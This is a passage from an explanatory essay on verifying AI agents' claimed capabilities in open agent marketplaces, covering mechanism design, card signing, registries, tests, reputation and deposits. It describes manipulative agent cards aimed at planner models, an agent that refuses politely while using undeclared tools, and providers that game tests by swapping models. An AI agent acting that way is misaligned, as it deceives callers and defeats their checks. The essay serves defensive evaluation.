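Agents can also gain by underclaiming when they work as a team and share a reward. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) studies teams on the internet, where one agent can pose as several, several can pose as one, and any agent can hide a skill.

Suppose a contract review requires three skills, a, b and c, and is worth 1 in total. One agent has skill a and another has b and c. Neither can complete the review alone, so an equal split gives each of them 1/2. If the second agent registers under two names, one for each skill, the review appears to need three agents equally. Each name then receives 1/3, so the second agent collects 2/3. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no rule can treat interchangeable agents equally, pay out the full reward and also make false names unprofitable.

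Paying for skills instead of agents removes this problem, since it no longer matters how many names an agent uses. But it can reward agents for hiding skills. Suppose a job needs summarizing (skill a) and either of two translation methods (skills b and c). One way to divide the reward is the Shapley value, which averages how much each participant adds over all the orders in which they could join. Applied to skills, it gives 2/3 of the reward to a and 1/6 each to b and c, because b and c can replace each other. An agent with both b and c therefore receives 1/3, but if it hides c, b becomes indispensable and the agent receives 1/2.

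| Trick | How the team divides the reward | Share if honest | Share after the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent uses two names | Equally among agents, all three skills needed | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Two agents pose as one | Shapley value for agents, a plus b or c needed | 1/3 together | 1/2 together |
| An agent hides a skill | Shapley value for skills, a plus b or c needed | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Yokoo and colleagues propose the anonymity-proof core, a division that resists all three tricks. It pays for skills, gives no group a reason to break away and work alone, and never pays an agent less for declaring more skills. In the translation example, it can give the whole reward to skill a and nothing to b or c. Hiding c then gains nothing, but the translator also earns nothing for work the team needs, so a real translator with any costs would leave.

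Sometimes no division meets all these conditions. A weaker version always exists, but it may leave some group better off working alone. A follow-up paper, *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Ohta, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2006), proposes a solution that always exists, is unique, and pays the same for interchangeable skills.

Some agents might not lie if a profitable lie is hard to calculate. Yokoo and colleagues show that when a team uses the Shapley value for agents, working out whether false names would help is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. This is weak protection in practice because many cases are small, like the three-skill example, which anyone can work out by hand.

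### Claims that can be false in only one direction

Yokoo and colleagues assume that an agent can hide a skill but can't pretend to have one. They argue that the team would discover such a lie as soon as it asked the agent to use the skill. That is reasonable for an agent that claims to speak French and can't produce a sentence of it, but not for the clause summarizer, which produced a fluent summary that got the parties wrong.

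Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, study agents whose true characteristics limit what they can claim. An agent with skills b and c might be able to claim both, either or neither, while one with only b can claim b or nothing. They show when the revelation principle still holds under such limits. The condition is that if one type of agent can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. Hiding skills satisfies this condition, because an agent that can hide c and then b can also hide both.

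If a test of reliability catches only large exaggerations, a rule that makes every provider truthful might not select the providers the caller wants. Suppose a short test exposes any claim more than 0.15 above the truth. Three providers have reliabilities of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the caller wants to accept only the better two. If it accepts claims of 0.75, the weakest provider can get in by claiming 0.75. If it requires a claim of 0.90, the middle provider can get in by exaggerating, but the test would expose the weakest if it made the same claim. The caller then gets the two providers it wants, but only because the middle one lies. A rule that made everyone truthful couldn't achieve this through acceptance and rejection alone.

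Payments give the caller more options. Nirvikar Singh and Donald Wittman (2001) suggest that Green and Laffont's condition may be too restrictive. They study rules that combine partial checks with compensating payments and don't require every report to be truthful. Such rules can allow efficient trade between a buyer and a seller where it would otherwise be impossible.

### Providers that are sincerely wrong

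These rules reward a provider for reporting what it believes, which helps less when its beliefs are wrong, as language models' beliefs about their own reliability often are. Here is what happens to A and B when each reports its beliefs honestly and the caller pays for results:

| What the agents believe | Winner | Winner's expected gain | Caller's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know their own reliability | A | $10 | $50 | $60 |
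| B believes its reliability is 0.80 | B | −$10 | $60 | $50 |
| A believes its reliability is 0.75 | B | $5 | $45 | $50 |
| Both believe they can't fail | B | −$20 | $70 | $50 |

An overconfident winner pays for its own mistake, and the caller is better off than if everyone had been right. This is an advantage over paying for claims, but the work still goes to the agent that produces less surplus. When both agents are overconfident, the caller gains $70 from a job that produces a surplus of only $50, and B makes up the difference. The advantage lasts only while the provider has money to pay its fines.

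Overconfident rivals can hurt an accurate provider too. If B believed its reliability was 0.68, it would report a surplus of $58 and still lose to A, but A's expected gain would fall from $10 to $2. Providers would then have less reason to pay for a better model.

Underconfidence is harder to correct. In the third row, A doesn't get the job, so it produces no result that could show it had underestimated its ability. B, which wins the job, has no reason to point out the error.

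Uncertainty can also make good rules impossible. In *Mechanism design with uncertain inputs (to err is human to forgive divine)*, Feige and Tennenholtz (2011) consider a machine that has to finish as many jobs as possible before a deadline. Each job's owner reports how long it will take. A truthful rule achieves the best possible schedule if owners know the lengths, but if they are even slightly unsure, no rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result. Their problem involves scheduling rather than choosing a provider, so this doesn't prove that the rule for A and B must do as badly.

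Designers can also plan for participants that behave irrationally. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) looks for rules that work when up to k participants fail to act in their own interest and nobody knows which ones. Porter and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the rational participants know one another's private information, which strangers in a registry don't. It also requires a limit on how many participants can be faulty, which is hard to set if most language models are overconfident.

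## What can signatures, tests and track records establish?

Payment rules act on what a provider believes about itself, so they can't correct a provider that is sincerely wrong. A caller can also collect its own evidence by checking who published an agent card, looking for manipulative text, testing the agent, or studying its past work. Some of these checks can be mistaken for evidence of skill, but they concern only identity or permissions.

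### Signatures

A2A lets a provider sign its card with a private key, and a caller can check the signature with the matching public key. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for developers who build agents with the AG2 software, explains that a caller fetches a card before it has any reason to trust the provider. Anyone who alters the card on the way could send the caller to another server, remove a login requirement or add skills that the agent lacks. The signature lets the caller detect such changes. It also stays with the card when a registry stores and forwards it, whereas ordinary web encryption protects only a single connection.

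Signing a card and checking the signature are both optional. If a caller using AG2 turns on the check, its software rejects every unsigned card, because an attacker could otherwise avoid the check by deleting the signature. The caller would then also lose access to honest providers that haven't signed.

The caller needs a public key it already trusts. A company can exchange keys with a regular supplier, but a planner that finds a stranger in a registry may not have one. A signature can include a web address for the key. If the planner simply accepts the key there, it learns only that whoever signed the card controls that key.

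Signatures are more useful against break-ins. If an attacker takes over a trusted provider's website and replaces the card, the new card fails the signature check unless the attacker also has the private key. AG2 recommends keeping that key out of the program that serves the card, where possible.

A signed card also gives the caller a record of what the provider claimed, which would matter if providers were accountable for false claims, as Munindar Singh's idea of public commitments implies. But the record covers only the card that this caller received. AG2 lets a server rewrite its card for each request and then signs the new version, so two callers can hold validly signed cards with different descriptions.

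A valid signature wouldn't have exposed the clause summarizer. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that even a correctly signed card can contain deceptive claims.

### Credentials and registries

A credential is a claim about an agent, signed by someone other than the agent's provider. It is better evidence than a card if the issuer knows whether the claim is true and has no reason to lie, so the caller has to judge the issuer.

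*Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes a directory called the NANDA index, whose entries use a format called AgentFacts. An entry can list an agent's performance as well as its declared capabilities, and a third party can audit and certify both. This fills one of the gaps in the A2A card, which providers can embed in the new format. But providers can also certify themselves, and a self-certified accuracy figure is no better evidence than one on an A2A card.

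Another proposal with the same name, *AgentFacts* (2025), is stricter. It counts information as a fact only after a trusted authority has independently validated it, and compares the result to a notarized affidavit. But a notary normally confirms who signed an affidavit, not whether its contents are true. To certify a legal summarizer, an authority would have to go further and test its summaries.

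Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, describe a more detailed system. A central registry signs an identity card that ties an agent to its developer, its code, the person who operates it and the setting in which it runs. The author of each skill signs a separate credential for that agent, and so does the provider of each tool. Before dealing with the agent, a caller checks four things about each credential:

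- **Issuer.** The signature really comes from the skill's author or the tool's provider.
- **Subject.** The credential belongs to this agent, so another agent can't copy it.
- **Permissions.** The skill or tool doesn't need more access than the agent has.
- **Freshness.** The credential hasn't expired, and nobody has revoked it.

Zou and colleagues conclude that an agent can't advertise capabilities it doesn't possess, but this is true only if "capabilities" means permissions and installed skills, such as access to files or a particular code package. A planner looking for a contract reviewer would search for a label like "legal-review", and this system doesn't require a credential to support such labels. Zou and colleagues also state that the system secures identity and authorization, not "cognitive correctness". Their paper presents a design and leaves performance measurements to later work.

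The link to the agent's code could help with drift, because a new code package won't match the old identity card. But if the package calls a model on another company's server, that company could switch models without changing the code.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard that extends A2A with records on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The August 2025 draft has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number that leads to its agent card. The reputation registry supports feedback from callers. The validation registry lets a third party record a score from 0 to 100 for a piece of work. The design is meant to match security to the stakes of the task, from ordering a pizza to diagnosing a disease.

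Registration under the standard is not meant as proof of ability. According to CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, the specification includes a warning that an agent's advertised capabilities may not work or may be malicious.

A validator under ERC-8004 can re-run the job or check a proof from a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program ran. These methods could expose a provider that promised a strong model and used a weaker one. If the provider openly uses a weak model, they wouldn't expose its mistakes, because a faithful re-run can repeat them.

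| System | What the caller can confirm | What the caller still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond DNS* | That a third party certified a performance figure, if the provider obtained one | Whether the third party tested the agent well |
| *AgentFacts* | That an authority validated the information | Whether the authority can judge this kind of work |
| InterSAGE | Who built and runs the agent, and what it may access | Whether its answers are right |
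| ERC-8004 | Which identity a card belongs to, and what raters and validators recorded | Whether the raters and validators are honest and competent |

### Checking the text of a card

A caller can have software inspect a card before the planner's model reads it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD to do this. SECCARD checks that the card has the required fields, then uses fixed rules to look for suspicious features, such as invisible characters, unsupported superlatives or skills that don't fit the description. It also uses a language model to judge the card. This judge has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can't take control of the planner.

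The researchers tested nine judges on three sets of cards. For the largest set, they took 60 benign public cards and made ten altered copies of each, one for every type of attack in their classification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a second set of 260 synthetic attack cards. The third set was the corpus of 310 real cards, where the judges had to find the 28 that human annotators had labeled suspicious or malicious. Here are the results for six judges:

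| Judge | Altered cards caught | False alarms on the 60 originals | Synthetic cards caught | Suspicious or malicious real cards caught | Share of alarms on real cards that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% | 100% | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% | 96.4% | 27.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% | 100% | 17.8% |
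| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0% | 70.8% | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% | 96.4% | 39.1% |

GPT-5.5's false alarm rate of 1.7% comes from one card out of 60, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. On the real cards, 25 of its 39 alarms were right. The other 14 were false alarms, raised on 5.0% of the benign cards. If only one card in a hundred were bad and the same rates held, about 15% of GPT-5.5's alarms would be right. A company could have a person review the flagged cards, but a planner working alone would reject many good providers.

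The choice of judge model matters a great deal. Every judge received the same instructions, so the range from 25.8% to 92.3% on the synthetic cards came entirely from changing the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 found all 28 untrustworthy cards but also flagged 46% of the benign ones, so a judge that catches everything may still be of little use.

Even a perfect judge could detect only problems that show in a card's text. GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the altered cards with a deceptive skill, presumably because something in the wording or the combination of skills looked wrong. The clause summarizer's card has no such clue. The annotators also worked from the text alone, so a high score on the real cards shows that a judge agreed with human readers, but not that it identified the agents that do bad work.

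### Testing whether an agent stays within its skills

Somebody has to run an agent to learn how it behaves. Red Hat's testing tool, AgentTrust, uses an agent's card to generate requests within the declared skills, requests clearly outside them, and near misses such as the earlier question about snow in Boston. A language model then rates each reply from 0 to 1 for how well the agent kept to its card.

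If the tester can see inside the agent, AgentTrust also examines which tools it used. It first learns the agent's usual pattern from the requests within its skills, and then looks for departures from that pattern. Red Hat describes three kinds of violation, using its example of a weather agent:

| Violation | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope leakage | Asked for hiking trails near Denver, the agent calls its weather tool and recommends trails | The reply and the tool record |
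| Divergence between words and behavior | The agent politely refuses a request, but has already used a tool that isn't on its card | Only the tool record |
| Parametric override | The agent answers a weather question from memory, although it normally looks up the weather | The missing tool call |

Using a declared tool on a request outside the agent's skills halves the score for that reply, and answering from memory reduces it to zero. A single use of an undeclared tool reduces the agent's entire trust score to zero, because Red Hat then considers every other result unreliable.

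A caller usually can't see an unfamiliar agent's tool records, so it would miss one that refuses politely while doing something else. Red Hat also warns that the judge may share the agent's weaknesses, and that an agent with dozens of tools may use some too rarely for the test to establish what is normal. The post gives no error rate for AgentTrust.

AgentTrust also tests whether an agent keeps to its declared skills, which an agent can do while performing them badly. The clause summarizer was wrong about who pays, but it could still get a high score on this test because it summarizes clauses when asked and might refuse to book a flight.

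### Testing whether the answers are right

Mittal proposes that callers send a challenge, a task whose answer they already know, before trusting a provider with real work. For the summarizer, the challenge could be to summarize an old contract that a lawyer has read.

One challenge reveals little. With Mittal's reliabilities of 0.92 for the better type of provider and 0.55 for the weaker type, the weaker type still passes more than half the time. Suppose a caller instead sends ten contracts and requires at least eight correct summaries. If errors are independent, the chance that exactly k of n summaries are right is:

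[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

Adding the chances of eight, nine and ten correct summaries gives the chance of passing. The table also shows a longer test with the same pass mark of 80%:

| True reliability | Passes with at least 8 of 10 | Passes with at least 24 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 96% | 99% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 61% |
| 0.55 | 10% | 0.4% |

If half of all providers are the better type, they make up about 91% of those that pass the short test. If only a tenth are, they make up 52%, because more weak providers take the test and pass by luck. A weak provider that can try again with new contracts has a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven attempts.

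Unlike a fine, a test doesn't depend on what the provider believes. A provider that overestimates its agent fails as often as one that lies. An honest provider can also learn something new about its own agent from the test.

However, ten challenges are a lot of extra work for a planner that needs one summary. Mittal estimates that screening adds at most one extra call for each new pairing of a provider and a task, but that estimate is too low if the caller wants to be reasonably sure. The challenges also have to resemble the real work, because results on ten two-page agreements are poor evidence of how a provider will handle an eighty-page contract.

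### When does testing keep weak providers out?

Mittal's second main result gives the conditions under which a test can separate the two types. Let g be what a provider gains when callers take it for the better type instead of the weaker one. An honest provider of the better type pays c_H to pass the test, and a weak provider pays c more than that to fake a pass. Separation requires both of these conditions:

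c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H

The conditions follow from comparing payoffs. A strong provider's payoff from passing is g − c_H, so it takes the test only if c_H is no more than g. A weak provider's payoff would be g − c_H − c, so it stays away if c_H + c is more than g. If c_H is zero, the second condition becomes c > g.

In the earlier example, where a provider's reward in dollars equals its perceived reliability, g is 37 cents per task. If passing costs an honest provider 10 cents per task, faking has to cost at least 27 cents more than that. Because a provider also has to pay for the test, it will spend no more than g − c_H, here 27 cents, on improving its quality, so a test that is too expensive can discourage the investment it was meant to reward.

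Mittal's model assumes that a weak provider can pass by paying enough. One way to pay is to keep retaking the test. Suppose a pass is valid for 100 tasks, so a weak provider gains $37 in total by faking one, and computing costs 10 cents per summary:

| Test | Expected cost for the better type | Expected cost for the weaker type | Does faking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 10 | $1.04 | $10 | Yes |
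| At least 24 of 30 | $3.02 | About $750 | No |

The short test doesn't satisfy Mittal's condition, because a weak provider needs only about ten attempts on average to pass. The tester could use the longer test, charge for each attempt or limit the number of attempts. A limit works only if a provider can't come back under another name.

Even when both conditions hold, separation isn't guaranteed, because callers might ignore the test, and then no provider would pay to take it. Mittal rules this out with the standard assumption that callers who see an unexpected pass will conclude that the provider is the better type, since only that type could profit from the test. Human buyers and language models might not reason that carefully.

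### Sharing test results

An attestation is a signed statement by a third party about how a provider performed when tested. Many callers can then rely on one careful test. Mittal suggests that a card could state, for example, that an agent summarizes indemnification clauses with a reliability of about 0.91. The entry would also list the benchmark, its size and date, and the model version, include a warning that accuracy falls beyond about 8,000 tokens, and expire after 30 days.

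The size of the test matters because a score of 91 out of 100 is compatible with a true reliability from about 84% to 95%. On a test that small, two providers whose scores differ by a few points may be equally good.

The attester may be dishonest, or may depend on fees from the providers it tests. Mittal proposes making attesters publish enough for others to repeat the test, and recording attestations in a public log, as Certificate Transparency does for website certificates. An attester could also post a deposit that it would lose if a repeat of the test showed an inflated score. Callers could compare the attester's ratings with their own results, and go back to testing providers themselves if they stopped trusting it.

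These safeguards are better at catching invented scores than at catching biased tests. An attester that wants to please a provider can choose short, standard contracts and publish an accurate record of an easy test. Publishing the contracts also lets a developer train an agent on them. Keeping them secret prevents this but stops outsiders from repeating the test. Mittal accepts that tests and attestations provide weaker evidence when the test data are private or the agent's outputs vary from run to run.

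A provider's reliability can also change after it passes a test. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.60 the next day, a 30-day attestation can mislead callers for another 29 days. Repeating the 8-out-of-10 test at that point would catch the decline 83% of the time. Mittal would also cancel old evidence whenever the version changes, but a provider can replace its model without changing the version number. A provider that recognizes a test can also use its best model for the test and a cheaper one for real work.

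### Track records

Real work also provides evidence if someone eventually finds out whether it was right. A track record gives a provider something to lose as well. Mittal's formula for lost future business is δpg / (1 − δ). Suppose callers have a 20% chance per period of catching an overclaiming provider (p = 0.2). If the provider values next period's dollar at 90 cents (δ = 0.9), its expected loss is 1.8g, which is more than it gains from overclaiming. If it values that dollar at 80 cents (δ = 0.8), the expected loss is only 0.8g, which is less than it gains. A provider that expects to leave the market soon also places a low value on future income, even if it is well run.

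Mittal treats this loss as part of c, so tests and track records can both add to c. If honest providers lose nothing by passing a test, and an impostor would already lose 0.8g through its reputation, the test has to add only a little more than 0.2g.

The records in a new network can offer little evidence about its agents, as ERC-8004 shows. *AgentValve* (2026), citing an earlier study of the standard on three blockchains, reports that more than 98% of feedback records contain neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Someone reading those records can't tell whether the raters ever used the agent. A single top score was also enough to lift the typical rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. According to *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, about 95% of some 34,000 registered agents had no clients.

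One published version of Ethereum's *ERC 8004* standard is designed to prevent unauthorized feedback. An agent that accepts a task is expected to sign an authorization for that client, who can then leave a score from 0 to 100. This would keep strangers from posting bad reviews, but a provider could still authorize accounts it controls. Requiring proof of payment raises the cost of fake reviews only slightly, because a provider that pays itself gets most of the money back.

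### What happens when a new name is cheap?

In his 2002 paper "The Sybil Attack", John Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network can't rule out one party posing as many under realistic conditions. A provider with many names can use them to praise itself. It can also abandon a name with a bad record, so the loss in Mittal's formula shrinks to what the provider loses by starting again.

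Callers can protect themselves by treating newcomers worse than established agents. In their 2001 paper "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that this distrust is hard to avoid when people can change names freely, and that it harms honest newcomers too.

Treating newcomers like weak providers isn't enough to deter overclaiming. With the earlier numbers, a provider known to be weak earns 55 cents per task, and one that passes for the better type earns 92 cents. If newcomers start at 55 cents, a weak provider loses nothing by overclaiming until somebody catches it, because it can then start again as a newcomer at the pay it would have earned honestly.

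Suppose instead that newcomers earn only 35 cents per task during a trial period, and that callers later have a 20% chance per task of catching a weak provider that overclaims. Such a provider can then overclaim for five tasks on average and earn an extra $1.85. To make this unprofitable, the trial has to cost it more than $1.85 in lost pay, which takes ten tasks at a loss of 20 cents each. But a good newcomer loses 57 cents on each of the same ten tasks, or $5.70. Some good newcomers won't accept that, so the established providers will face less competition.

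A registration fee of $2 would deter the same impostor and cost the good newcomer less. Friedman and Resnick also considered names that a person can obtain only once. InterSAGE moves toward this by tying each agent to a human operator, who can prove their identity with a Google or GitHub login. Such logins are easy to create, though, so enforcing one name per person would need stronger proof of identity.

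Callers can also give more weight to ratings from agents they already trust. Mittal suggests that an agent should gain some standing when trusted agents vouch for it. A hundred false accounts that praise one another would then count for little until a trusted agent vouched for one of them. But this favors providers that joined early and know trusted agents. An honest newcomer may do better to ask for a test, since it can pass one without connections.

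### Deposits

Under a deposit scheme, a provider locks up money before it takes work. It gets the money back if it behaves well and loses some or all of it if its claim proves false, and it can't avoid that loss by changing its name. In the last example, any deposit above $1.85 would make overclaiming unprofitable, because the impostor gains 37 cents per task but has a 20% chance of losing the deposit. Unlike a registration fee, a deposit costs a good provider little if it eventually gets the money back.

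A good provider also makes mistakes. If one wrong summary could lose it the deposit, a provider with a reliability of 0.92 would be at risk on 8% of its jobs. Basing the decision on a batch of checked results would be safer. Under the 8-out-of-10 rule, the 0.92 provider would lose its deposit in 4% of audits, compared with 90% for a provider with a reliability of 0.55.

The deposit also has to grow with the amount of unchecked work. An impostor that takes 100 tasks at once could earn an extra $37 before anyone sees the first result, so a $2 deposit would not deter it. *AgentValve* similarly warns that a buyer that lets a reputation score alone determine its payments has no limit on what it could lose if the score is false. The buyer can limit its losses by starting a new provider on small jobs and waiting for the results.

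Somebody still has to decide whether the provider loses its deposit. De Rossi and colleagues leave such penalties to other protocols. One participant in the discussion thread *ERC-8004* argues that a deposit offers too little security for most uses unless there is also a way to verify work and settle disputes.

A developer describes one such procedure in the thread *ERC-8004*. On the developer's system, AgentChain, a provider locks up a deposit and returns its result, which anyone watching can then dispute. The two sides narrow their disagreement over repeated rounds to a single step of the computation, which takes 11 rounds if there are four billion steps. The system checks that step, and the loser's deposit goes to the winner.

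This works when the dispute is about whether a computer followed its program. In the contract review, the summarizer may have followed its program and still named the wrong party. To decide who should get the deposit, someone would have to read the indemnification clause.
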